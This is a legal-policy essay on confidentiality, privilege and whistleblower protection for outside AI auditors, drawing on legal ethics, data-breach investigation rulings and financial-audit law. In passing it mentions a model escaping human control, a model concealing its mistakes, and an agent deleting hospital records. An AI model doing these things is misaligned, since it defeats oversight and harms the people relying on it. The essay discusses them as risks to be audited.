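The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(b) lists seven exceptions to the duty of confidentiality. All seven permit disclosure but don't require it, and the lawyer may reveal only as much as seems reasonably necessary. The broadest allows disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. A lawyer may also disclose information to prevent a client's crime or fraud from causing substantial financial injury, or to limit or repair the injury afterwards, but only if the client used the lawyer's services to commit the crime or fraud. The remaining exceptions let lawyers get advice about their own ethical duties, defend themselves in disputes over their work, obey other laws and court orders, and check for conflicts of interest when they change firms.

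Some states have turned the exception for death and bodily harm into a duty to disclose. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* explains that Illinois requires disclosure at the same threshold at which the Model Rule only permits it. A rule published by North Dakota Courts also requires disclosure.

Under an official comment to the Model Rule, harm is reasonably certain if someone will suffer it imminently, or if there is a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The Oregon State Bar quotes the comment's example of a client who has accidentally polluted a town's drinking water with toxic waste. The lawyer may alert the authorities if people who drink the water run a substantial risk of a deadly or disabling illness and the warning is needed to prevent or limit the harm.

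### A small chance of many deaths

An auditor's finding may be just as serious without being reasonably certain in this sense. An auditor might estimate, for example, that if a developer releases a model, there is a 2% chance someone will use it within a year in an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 98% chance nobody dies. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20.

If 2,000 people drink the polluted water and each independently has a 1% chance of dying from it, the expected number of deaths is again 20. But the chance that everyone survives is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so somebody will almost certainly die. A lawyer who knew about the water could therefore speak, but an auditor whose contract used the same words probably could not, because releasing the model would very probably kill nobody. The auditor could argue that a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths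 is a "substantial threat", but that would stretch a phrase meant to explain what "reasonably certain" means.

The 2% is also an estimate, and the true figure might be several times higher or lower. Psychiatrists objected similarly in *Tarasoff* that their predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The Supreme Court of California replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings. It doubted that a therapist whose patient planned to assassinate the President could stay silent just because the prediction might be wrong.

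The *Tarasoff* standard of "serious danger" suits an auditor better than "reasonably certain" harm, because a danger can be serious because of its size as well as its probability. But Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the decision, asked what professional standards there were for predicting violence. AI auditors would find that question even harder, since they have not agreed how likely a mass killing must be before they should try to stop a release. Even if an auditor's estimates of a 2% chance of harm within a year were exactly right, the harm would not occur in that year after about 49 of every 50 warnings. A contract could prevent some disputes by specifying both a probability and a scale of harm, such as a 1% chance of more than 50 deaths.

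### Whom to tell, and in what order

The Massachusetts court expected a lawyer to try to dissuade the client first and to make a limited disclosure if that failed. An auditor should likewise begin with the people at the developer who can delay the release. Weak evidence is enough at this stage, because telling a company about its own model reveals no secret, and the engineers may be able to show that the test was faulty. If they dismiss the warning without a good answer, the auditor can take it to senior management and the board, in writing and while there is still time to act. The auditor should also consult its own lawyer early, as Dieter did.

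If the developer still intends to go ahead, the auditor should next tell a government authority. Before then, the auditor should repeat the test if time allows, and be able to say how likely the harm is, how bad it could be and how uncertain the estimate is. The auditor should then warn the people at risk, if it can identify them. Nobody can warn the unknown victims of a future attack, but if a model can break into a particular hospital system, the system's manufacturer may be able to fix the flaw. The auditor should tell the public only when nobody else will act and the harm is close. An imminent release might justify skipping some of these steps.

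*Tarasoff* also requires a therapist to warn discreetly and to preserve the patient's privacy as far as preventing the danger allows. Under the same rule, an auditor would describe the danger and the evidence for it, but would not hand over weights or publish instructions for an attack.

The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff also shows that telling an authority may not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, points out that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of AI incidents, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. An auditor could report a dangerous model to either office, and the developer could still release it on schedule.

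### Getting past a nondisclosure agreement

Even if an auditor's nondisclosure agreement has no exception for danger, the U.S. Code's *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions* gives some protection to an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney. Because the protection applies to an "individual" rather than an "employee", it should cover an outside auditor's staff, though probably not the auditing organization.

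The protection applies only to liability under trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract. According to PolicyRisk's *§1833 Exceptions to Prohibitions*, the person must also be speaking to the official or attorney solely to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law. That would exclude a warning about a dangerous model when no one is suspected of breaking the law.

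California's SB 53 makes a violation easier to find. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The larger developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that fails a certain test, then prepares to release one that failed, an auditor could reasonably suspect a violation and report it under the federal protection.

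SB 53 also has its own whistleblower protections for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping human control.

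That definition does not require the harm to be likely, so the 2% estimate might qualify if the attack were of a listed kind. The Institute for Law & AI still worries that potential whistleblowers will struggle to tell whether a novel, uncertain risk meets the threshold. It also notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it.

According to the Institute, outside auditors do much the same work as these employees but get none of the protection. Earlier versions of the bill would have covered contractors. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, which included removing contractors and a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Some contractors may still be able to argue that they count as employees. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower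 Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises developers to check their suppliers' contracts, because California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. That argument might help someone who works full time inside a developer, but it would be harder to apply to the staff of an independent evaluator.

California's general whistleblower law probably prevents an evaluator from punishing its own employee for reporting a developer's lawbreaking to the government, but it would not stop the developer from refusing to let the evaluator test its next model. Financial auditors, by contrast, sometimes have a legal duty to report a client's illegal acts.

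A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further and cover independent contractors as well as employees. But it defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, so it might not cover people paid by an evaluator, especially one that tests models without charge. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows no action on the Senate bill since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day in May 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to forbid restrictive confidentiality agreements and to protect public disclosure when danger is imminent. For now, an auditor's safest course is to negotiate, before starting work, for permission to warn.

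### Should the auditor have to testify?

An auditor who gives a lawful warning has no privilege to rely on afterwards. Prosecutors, regulators and injured users could subpoena the test results and the people who ran the tests. A developer could use the reasoning in *Purcell* to argue that, if every warning makes the auditor a witness, companies will tell auditors less and auditors will hesitate to warn.

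But Purcell's warning let the police stop the fire, and they had the gasoline and the bottles as evidence. If a developer ignores an auditor's warning and people die, the warning may be the best proof that the developer knew of the danger. A rule that kept the warning out of court would protect the developer from the consequences of ignoring it.

Tyree's lawyer also knew of the plan only because Tyree had told him, whereas an auditor learns much of what matters by testing the model. A legislature could therefore protect what engineers tell an auditor in confidence but let the auditor testify about the tests and the warning. An engineer who admits that the company plans to release a model despite a failed test would be in roughly Tyree's position, and the admission would stay out of court. But if the developer gave the auditor a doctored checkpoint to get a favorable report and mislead a regulator,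 it would be using the audit to commit fraud, and an equivalent of the crime-fraud exception should remove the protection.

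## The Capital One breach report and investigators hired through lawyers

Since auditors have no privilege of their own, many companies try to use their lawyers' privilege. The lawyers hire the technical expert, direct the work and receive the report, and the company claims the findings are part of its legal advice. Courts have often ruled on this arrangement in lawsuits over data breaches, where customers want to read the report on how the hackers got in.

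### The accountant in *Kovel*

Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills, worked for a law firm that specialized in tax. A grand jury investigating one of the firm's clients asked him why the client had sent him a statement of assets and liabilities. Kovel refused to answer, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. Kovel argued that anything a client told him was privileged because he worked for lawyers. The government argued that what a client told an accountant could never be privileged.

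Judge Friendly (1961), in *United States v. Kovel*, rejected both positions. Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, he compared the accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language doesn't lose the privilege by bringing an interpreter, and the lawyer may send the client to tell the interpreter his story first. Accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers, so the privilege can also cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand the client.

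But the privilege applies only if the client wants the lawyer's advice. It does not cover a client who wants the accountant's advice, or just accounting, and lawyers cannot create a privilege "simply by placing accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls". The record did not show why the client had been dealing with Kovel rather than with a lawyer, so Friendly sent the case back for the trial judge to find out.

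Courts still read *Kovel* narrowly. In August 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware called it an extension of an already narrow privilege. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm that tracks these rulings, says the only outside helpers *Kovel* covers are usually translators or interpreters. In *United States v. Ackert* (reproduced by FindLaw), the Second Circuit itself described *Kovel* as covering an accountant whose role is to clarify what client and lawyer say to each other.

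An AI auditor usually tests the model and finds out things that neither the developer nor its lawyers knew, whereas an interpreter only passes on what the client already knows. Attorney-client privilege might cover an expert who sits with counsel and explains an engineer's account of a training run, but it probably would not cover the expert's own test results.

Judge Rakoff applied these limits in *Heppner*, the case of the defendant who drafted defense reports with Claude. According to Curl and Kshirsagar, he considered whether Claude could act as a lawyer's helper under *Kovel*, but the defense lawyers conceded that they had not told Heppner to use it. That concession also defeated Heppner's claim to work-product protection. In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that the ChatGPT sessions of a plaintiff who had no lawyer were protected as work product. Raju concludes in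 *The Counsel Nexus* that attorney-client privilege for AI conversations depends on whether a lawyer directed the use of the AI. Whether users' chats should be privileged is a different question from whether a developer can protect an audit. In the breach cases, a lawyer's direction has often not been enough to protect an investigator's report.

### Capital One's report

Companies that investigate a breach usually also claim work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation and does not require the expert to act as an interpreter. Work-product protection was the only issue before the judge in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

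Capital One, a US bank, signed a general contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant in November 2015. Under a further agreement in January 2019, Mandiant would respond to any security incident by analyzing the attack, helping repair the damage and writing a final report. The bank paid a retainer for this work and recorded it as a "business critical" expense. The retainer bought 285 hours of Mandiant's services, according to the National Law Review.

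In July 2019, Capital One confirmed that it had suffered a breach. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20, and on July 24 the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. The services and payment terms stayed the same, but Mandiant would now take directions from Debevoise and deliver its report to the law firm. On July 26, they added some testing of the bank's systems. The first customer sued on July 30.

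Mandiant finished its report in September. Debevoise received it first, and copies then went to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. Capital One paid Mandiant from the existing retainer and, once that ran out, from its cybersecurity budget. In December the bank relabeled the payments as legal expenses, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

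A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing it, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order. To withhold the report, Capital One had to prove that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report otherwise. Everyone agreed that litigation had been likely, so the dispute was over the second point.

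Capital One argued that this comparison should not apply to a report written after a breach, when lawsuits were already likely. Trenga disagreed, and pointed out that the bank had earlier accepted the two-part test. Capital One also argued that an ordinary investigation would have focused on repairs, whereas Debevoise had steered Mandiant towards legal liability. But the agreements before and after the breach described virtually identical work. The bank's only significant evidence of a difference was that lawyers had directed the investigation and received the report first. The bank also produced a short internal report by its own cybersecurity staff, but nothing suggested that Mandiant's ordinary report would have resembled it.

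Sharing the report with 50 employees also counted against Capital One. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* explains that the magistrate judge treated the distribution as evidence of the report's purpose, not as a waiver of protection. So many people in the business and at its regulators had a use for the report that the bank would have wanted it even without a lawsuit.

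The budget entries probably mattered less than the matching contracts, because a company can easily charge real legal work to the wrong account. It is much harder to explain why lawyers preparing a defense needed exactly the services the bank had bought six months before it discovered the breach.

### Four other breaches

Magistrate Judge Keyes (2015), in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, protected most of the documents he examined because Target had run two separate investigations. One team from Verizon worked for the credit card companies, and Target gave its report to the plaintiffs. Another Verizon team worked for Target's lawyers, and the two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation. But Keyes made Target hand over its chief executive's updates to the board, which concerned the business and did not ask for legal advice. He read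 only a sample of the disputed documents and limited his ruling to those.

The credit-reporting company Experian, whose lawyers hired Mandiant to investigate its breach, also kept its report confidential. The plaintiffs argued that Experian would have had to investigate anyway. Judge Guilford (2017), in *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation*, agreed that the law and a contract required it to, but held that a report can be protected even if litigation wasn't the only reason for it. One reason he gave was that the full report never went to Experian's incident response team, which would have needed it if the report had been meant mainly to help fix the company's systems.

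Clark Hill, a law firm, copied Target's approach less successfully. Hackers had obtained a client's confidential information, and he sued. The firm said that its usual security company had carried out the ordinary investigation, while the consultants Duff & Phelps had worked for its outside lawyers. Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, found little evidence of two investigations. There was no sign that the usual company had produced any findings, and its work seemed to stop on the day Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also stated in formal answers that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. Boasberg rejected the firm's *Kovel* argument too, because the report contained pages of advice on tightening security, which showed that the firm had wanted expertise in cybersecurity rather than help in understanding its client.

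Rutter's, a chain of stores, hired lawyers the day it received two security alerts, and the lawyers hired the investigation firm Kroll the next day. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania noted in *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021) that Kroll's contract described the purpose of the work as finding out whether anyone had compromised the company's data. Rutter's could hardly have been preparing for lawsuits over a breach when it didn't yet know whether one had happened. Its vice president of technology also testified that he had not been contemplating lawsuits and that Kroll would have done the work regardless.

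| Company | Was there a separate ordinary investigation? | Who received the report prepared through lawyers? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes, and the plaintiffs received its report | No sign of wide sharing | Mostly |
| Experian | Its own response team worked without the full report | Its lawyers, and a business partner's lawyers in redacted form | Yes |
| Capital One | Only a short internal report | The board, about 50 employees, regulators and an accounting firm | No |
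| Clark Hill | It claimed one, with little evidence | Its lawyers, some leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | No |
| Rutter's | The ruling mentions none | Rutter's, apparently straight from Kroll | No |

Lawyers helped hire the investigators in all five cases, so their involvement cannot explain why only two companies succeeded. The companies that lost needed the report to run their businesses and could not show that they would otherwise have obtained the same information from someone else. Experian is the less secure of the two successes, because Mandiant had worked for it before and Trenga observed that Guilford had not compared the old and new engagements in any detail. All five are trial-court rulings, which other judges are free to reject. McGuireWoods (2021) counted only a handful of companies that had won work-product protection for a breach investigation.

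### AI safety tests run through counsel

Lawyers have proposed the same arrangement for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, wrote during the Biden administration that no court had ruled on the question. They thought privilege would probably cover tests that a lawyer directs to advise on compliance with particular laws, such as a test of whether a model that screens job applicants discriminates by race. The claim would rest on attorney-client privilege, which doesn't require the developer to expect a lawsuit.

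Eichen and his co-authors accept that the argument is weaker for general tests of a model's performance. It is weaker still for safety tests before release. A developer that runs the same dangerous-capability tests on every new model would have run them on this one without a lawyer, so the results are business records. A published safety framework makes this easy to prove, because it shows that the developer had promised to run the tests anyway. A standing contract with an evaluator would also be evidence of this, as Capital One's contract with Mandiant was.

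Arguing that the law requires the tests wouldn't help much either. Rutter's vice president also declared that Kroll's report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify people affected by the breach. The magistrate judge replied that only litigation counts for work-product protection, and a duty to notify people is not litigation. The same is true of a duty to have an audit.

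A developer has a better claim after an accident. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and the hospital threatens to sue. The developer's lawyers ask its usual evaluator to find out why. If the evaluator works under its existing contract and sends the results to the safety team, the developer is in Capital One's position. To be in Target's position, it would need an ordinary investigation that explains the failure to its engineers, and a separate team working for the lawyers on questions such as whether the developer took reasonable care. Eichen and his co-authors recommend hiring a different company for the legal work.

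Even then, a court might override work-product protection if the hospital could not repeat the investigation. Experian's opponents argued that Mandiant must have examined live servers, which could no longer be inspected in the same state. They lost because Mandiant had used stored copies, which they could get and have their own expert examine. If a developer updates or deletes the model after counsel's expert has tested it, the hospital could argue, as Experian's opponents did, that it cannot repeat the investigation.

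Privilege would not protect the underlying facts. Eichen and his co-authors warn that opposing lawyers can question employees about what a model can do, even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report. Clark Hill had refused to answer written questions about why the attack on it happened, arguing that its understanding came from its lawyers' consultants, but Boasberg ordered it to answer.

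An evaluator's public report on a new model cannot be privileged, because a report written for publication was never confidential. Friendly made a similar point in a footnote to *Kovel* about information that a client hands over so that someone will pass it to the tax authorities. The evaluator's unpublished notes might be privileged if the work qualified in the first place, but publishing even a summary can put the privilege for the underlying findings at risk. Eichen and his co-authors advise that it is safest to disclose nothing from privileged red teaming to regulators or the public, or as little as possible. A developer that follows this advice cannot use the work to reassure anyone outside the company.

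### Would privilege make audits better?

The main argument for protecting these reports is that people won't write them otherwise. Thorough red teaming produces many written records, and a company that fears a plaintiff will read them may test less or keep its conclusions vague. A JD Supra commentary on the Experian ruling makes the same argument for breach investigators. Its author thinks they should not have to worry that a plaintiff's lawyer will misread their reports, and wants a statute to protect them.

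Capital One also warned Trenga that companies would now either stop keeping an investigator on retainer or bring in an unfamiliar one after a breach, when speed matters most. He answered that they could use separate contracts, investigators or teams. That is a fair legal answer, but it means paying for two investigations, which a small AI developer might not be able to afford.

The breach cases suggest that companies will investigate with or without privilege. Clark Hill needed to know how its attackers got in, and Rutter's own witness said that Kroll's work would have gone ahead regardless. The cases are weaker evidence of how frankly investigators write when they expect their opponents to read the report, because Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's all claimed that their reports were protected. A developer will test its models for the same practical reasons, but it could still tell the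 testers to report by telephone instead of in writing.

However, secrecy keeps findings from people who could use them, including the public and the developer's own engineers. Guilford counted it in Experian's favor that the staff repairing its systems had not seen the report. Eichen and his co-authors advise developers to share privileged results with as few people as possible, and only with those who deal with the legal risks. But if a red team finds that a model conceals its mistakes, the researchers who train the next model should be among the first to read the details.

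Running two investigations solves this problem only if the ordinary one fully explains the failure. The engineers can then fix the model, but a plaintiff can obtain that report, so the privilege protects little more than the lawyers' own analysis. If the developer keeps the ordinary investigation thin to limit what a plaintiff can learn, the engineers also learn less about the failure.

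## Financial auditors, who have a duty of confidentiality but no privilege

Every year, public companies show their financial records to outside accountants, whose notes are not protected from use in court by any privilege. Financial auditing is therefore the best working example of outsiders examining a company's secrets under a duty of confidentiality alone. It works partly because a company can face serious consequences for hiding things from its auditor, while an AI developer does not yet face such consequences.

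### The tax papers in *Arthur Young*

The accounting firm Arthur Young & Co. audited the oil company Amerada Hess, and had to check that Amerada had set aside enough money for extra taxes it might owe. To check this, an auditor looks for positions on the tax return that the IRS might reject, asks managers about them and estimates what each could cost, often assuming the worst. The auditor's notes, called tax accrual workpapers, therefore list the weakest points of the return. An AI auditor checking a developer's safety claims would write a similar list of the claims most likely to be false, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want it as much as the IRS would want the workpapers.

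In 1975 the IRS began a routine audit of Amerada and found questionable payments of $7,830 from a "special disbursement account". It opened a criminal investigation and demanded all of Arthur Young's files on the company. Amerada told the firm not to comply, but a trial court ordered it to. The Second Circuit, which had decided *Kovel*, then created a new protection for the tax accrual workpapers, modeled on work-product protection for lawyers. It reasoned that investors depend on companies being frank with their auditors, and that companies would be less frank if the IRS could read the auditors' notes.

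In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had given the IRS broad power to demand records, that federal law had no accountant-client privilege, and that any new exception was for Congress to make. (In 1998 Congress did create a limited privilege for accountants' tax advice in civil tax disputes with the government, but that is a privilege for advice, not for audits.)

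Burger also rejected the comparison with lawyers. A lawyer is the client's loyal adviser and must present the client's case in the best possible light. An auditor certifies a company's accounts for others to rely on, and owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors, shareholders and the investing public. Burger called this a "public watchdog" function. In a footnote he added that investors must also believe the auditor is independent. If the auditor's papers had a lawyer's protection, investors might take the auditor for the company's advocate, and the audit could lose its value.

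Burger did not accept that companies would be less frank with their auditors without a privilege, although the Court had accepted that prediction about lawyers three years earlier in *Upjohn*. He distinguished the two because an auditor can respond to secrecy in a way that a lawyer can't. An auditor has to check the facts as far as possible rather than take the company's word for them. An auditor who becomes convinced that managers are holding back tax information cannot issue an unqualified opinion, which is the normal finding that the accounts are fair. The auditor must instead issue a qualified opinion, which finds the accounts fair except for a stated problem, issue an adverse opinion, which finds them unfair, or decline to give any opinion. All of these alarm investors, and Burger thought that responsible managers would not risk one to hide a doubtful tax position.

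This answer is incomplete because an auditor can object to missing information only after noticing that it is missing. A manager who expects the auditor not to notice risks little by withholding it. Burger also offered no data on how companies behave. But he was right that companies have a strong reason to cooperate. As the Justice Department explained in its brief in *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a company needs a clean opinion to meet the filing rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to keep its shares listed. The auditor won't give one without seeing the company's tax papers. Even a company that sees no chance of a successful IRS challenge, and so sets aside nothing for one, must document why.

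The Court was also somewhat reassured by the IRS's restraint. By the time of the decision, the agency had instructed examiners in its manual to seek these workpapers only in unusual circumstances, with a senior official's written approval, and after making every reasonable effort to get the facts from the company. The FTC could adopt the same policy towards AI evaluators without a new statute. That policy would not restrict private plaintiffs, who Burger thought would "surely" be entitled to an auditor's tax workpapers in a securities lawsuit.

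### What accountants promise their clients

The *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, forbids members to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent. Members may still disclose it to follow professional standards, obey the law, cooperate with reviews of their work or deal with disciplinary bodies. Like lawyers, they may also use client information to defend themselves if sued.

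Under the code, an accountant may comply with a valid and enforceable subpoena without telling the client. This rule protects clients much less than a lawyer's obligation to look for grounds to resist, and less than the promise of notice that the two professors gave Netscape. If AI evaluators adopted only the accountants' rule, a developer might learn of a subpoena only after the evaluator had handed over its notes. A developer should therefore insist on a contract that requires notice.

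The accountants' rule also has no exception for preventing death or injury. A code for AI auditors would have to add one, because AI auditors look for threats to people's lives, which accountants rarely come across.

Other parts of the code would suit AI auditing with little change. An accounting firm that works for competitors should remind its staff and those clients that it may not pass information from one client to another. If serving a new client would mean sharing confidential information that the new client could trace to an old one, the firm must get the old client's consent or turn down the work. An AI evaluator would face this problem if they had learned at one company which prompts defeat a safeguard and a rival asked for help with the same safeguard.

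The code also deals with clients who change accountants to hide something. An accountant who quits after discovering irregularities in a client's tax return can't simply tell the next accountant why. But if the next accountant calls, the first should suggest that they ask the client for permission to discuss everything freely. The new accountant then knows that something went wrong, without the first having revealed anything confidential. AI evaluators could agree to do the same without waiting for a law.

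Accountants who break the rules can face more than a lawsuit. State boards license and can discipline them, and a firm that audits public companies must also register with a federal audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the U.S. Code, the PCAOB can fine a firm up to $2 million for each violation of the law or of professional standards, or up to $15 million if the firm acted knowingly or recklessly or was repeatedly negligent. In those more serious cases, it can also bar individuals from the work and cancel the firm's registration. A developer can sue an AI evaluator that leaks its secrets, but the evaluator has no comparable license that could be revoked.

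### When an auditor must report its client

The accountants' code does not override other laws, and one law can force an auditor to report its own client to the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to audits of public companies. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred. If so, the auditor must inform the appropriate managers and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

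Most cases should end there. The auditor must go further only if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has failed to deal with it properly, and that failure would justify a non-standard opinion or the auditor's resignation. The auditor must then report directly to the full board, and the deadlines become very short.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may resign, but it must still send the report by the same deadline. No private party can sue the auditor over what the report says, and the SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to send it.

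Purcell, the lawyer who warned the police about his client's arson threat, was allowed to speak but not required to. Section 10A is closer to the duty that California's courts placed on therapists in *Tarasoff*, and it sets out the steps and deadlines in advance. A similar law for AI auditors would spare them from having to decide whether to break a confidence, and would protect them from being sued for reporting.

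However, section 10A applies only to violations of law, and a developer can often release a dangerous model without breaking any. An auditor who estimated a 2% chance that a model would cause a mass killing would have nothing to report under section 10A. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. But a law modeled on section 10A would still need a different test for which violations are serious enough to report, since a model can endanger people without affecting the developer's accounts. The test could be whether the violation makes one of the developer's public safety claims misleading.

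### Privileged inspections of the auditors

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Witnesses had told Congress that the previous regulator was ineffective. That regulator partly blamed private litigants, who wanted its files for lawsuits against accounting firms, because it had no power to refuse them.

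Section 105(b)(5) of the Act solved this problem by granting both of the protections that lawyers' clients have. It makes the PCAOB's inspection material "confidential and privileged as an evidentiary matter". The privilege prevents plaintiffs from obtaining the material through a court, and the confidentiality prevents members of the public from getting it from a federal agency through a freedom-of-information request. The PCAOB can share the material with the SEC, prosecutors and certain other authorities without ending the privilege, whereas companies usually can't count on keeping the privilege when they share their own privileged papers.

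This privilege covers the inspection and doesn't change the ruling in *Arthur Young*. A shareholder who sues over false accounts can't obtain the inspectors' criticisms of the audit, but can presumably still demand the original workpapers from the audit firm, because the firm wrote them for the audit rather than for the PCAOB.

According to its *Inspection Procedures*, the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to examine without the firm's input. They read the workpapers, interview the audit team and notify the firm in writing of any apparent problem. After the firm replies, the PCAOB decides what to include in its report. It publishes only part of the report immediately.

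| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| The auditor's opinion on the company's accounts | Everyone |
| The auditor's workpapers | The PCAOB, and anyone else with a valid legal demand |
| Inspectors' written comments and the firm's replies | The PCAOB, and the authorities it shares them with; the firm may also show them to its clients' audit committees |
| Part I of the inspection report, on flaws in particular audits | Everyone, but a letter such as "Issuer A" replaces the audited company's name |
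| Part II of the inspection report, on flaws in the firm's quality controls | The firm and the authorities; everyone, if the firm fails to fix the flaws in time |

The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to address the criticisms in Part II. If it does so to the PCAOB's satisfaction, the U.S. Code forbids the PCAOB to publish them. If the firm fails, it can ask the SEC to review the decision, and the PCAOB publishes the criticisms unless the SEC objects. The PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms on September 1, when it released further portions of two earlier reports. According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication reflects only whether the firm made enough effort and progress on those criticisms during the 12 months.

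A firm can therefore protect its reputation by fixing the problem, which gives it a better incentive than permanent secrecy or immediate publicity would. The law-journal article *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* quotes the PCAOB's report that firms have routinely agreed to carry out audit steps they had missed and to change their quality controls. This is some evidence that firms respond, but it comes from a regulator describing its own program, and the firms also knew that the regulator could punish them.

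A similar privilege for AI would belong to whoever inspects the AI auditors. The 12-month period would need to be shorter, because an evaluator with a faulty test for dangerous capabilities could wrongly clear several new models in a year.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the regulator is doing its job, as a dispute this year over the four largest accounting firms shows. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the firms' inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. The author calculates that chance alone would produce a fall that large about once in 6,000 times.

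The author suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed findings from the drafts. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. He admits that this is speculation, and there are more innocent explanations. For example, the inspectors choose audits partly by risk, so a change in how they choose could lower the rate even if audits hadn't improved and nobody had interfered. The public can't check, because the drafts and the firms' objections are privileged. The firms' clients can ask to see them, though, and the author thinks Congress could probably demand them.

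### What AI audits lack

The watchdog argument applies to any AI auditor whose report is meant for outsiders. Users, insurers and regulators who rely on the report need to believe that the auditor isn't on the developer's side, and a privilege like a lawyer's would give them reason to doubt that. An evaluator that only advises the developer in private is more like a consultant and could make a better case for privilege, but it shouldn't then present its opinion to the public as an independent check.

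Burger's answer about frankness is much harder to apply to AI developers, because it depends on the company needing the auditor's approval. Federal law requires public companies to have their accounts audited but has no such requirement for AI models. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, and the developers now hiring auditors under a White House accord do so voluntarily. A developer can therefore refuse to show an evaluator its incident reports and still release the model.

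The evaluator could at least tell the public what it wasn't allowed to see, much as a financial auditor can refuse to give an opinion, but only if its contract lets it publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's scope, timing and publication.

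AI auditors also have no settled standards to apply. A financial auditor follows generally accepted auditing standards to check a company's accounts against generally accepted accounting principles. If an AI evaluator reports that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer can reply that the evaluator used the wrong test or applied too strict a threshold, and neither can point to an agreed rule. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. At the lower levels, auditors have to trust more of what the company tells them, which Burger said a financial auditor must not do.

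The law also helps financial auditors stay independent. Section 10A bars them from selling services such as bookkeeping or financial system design to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to step aside after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers whose work is under review, hires the auditor and sets its pay. The AICPA's code forbids fees that depend on what the audit finds. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

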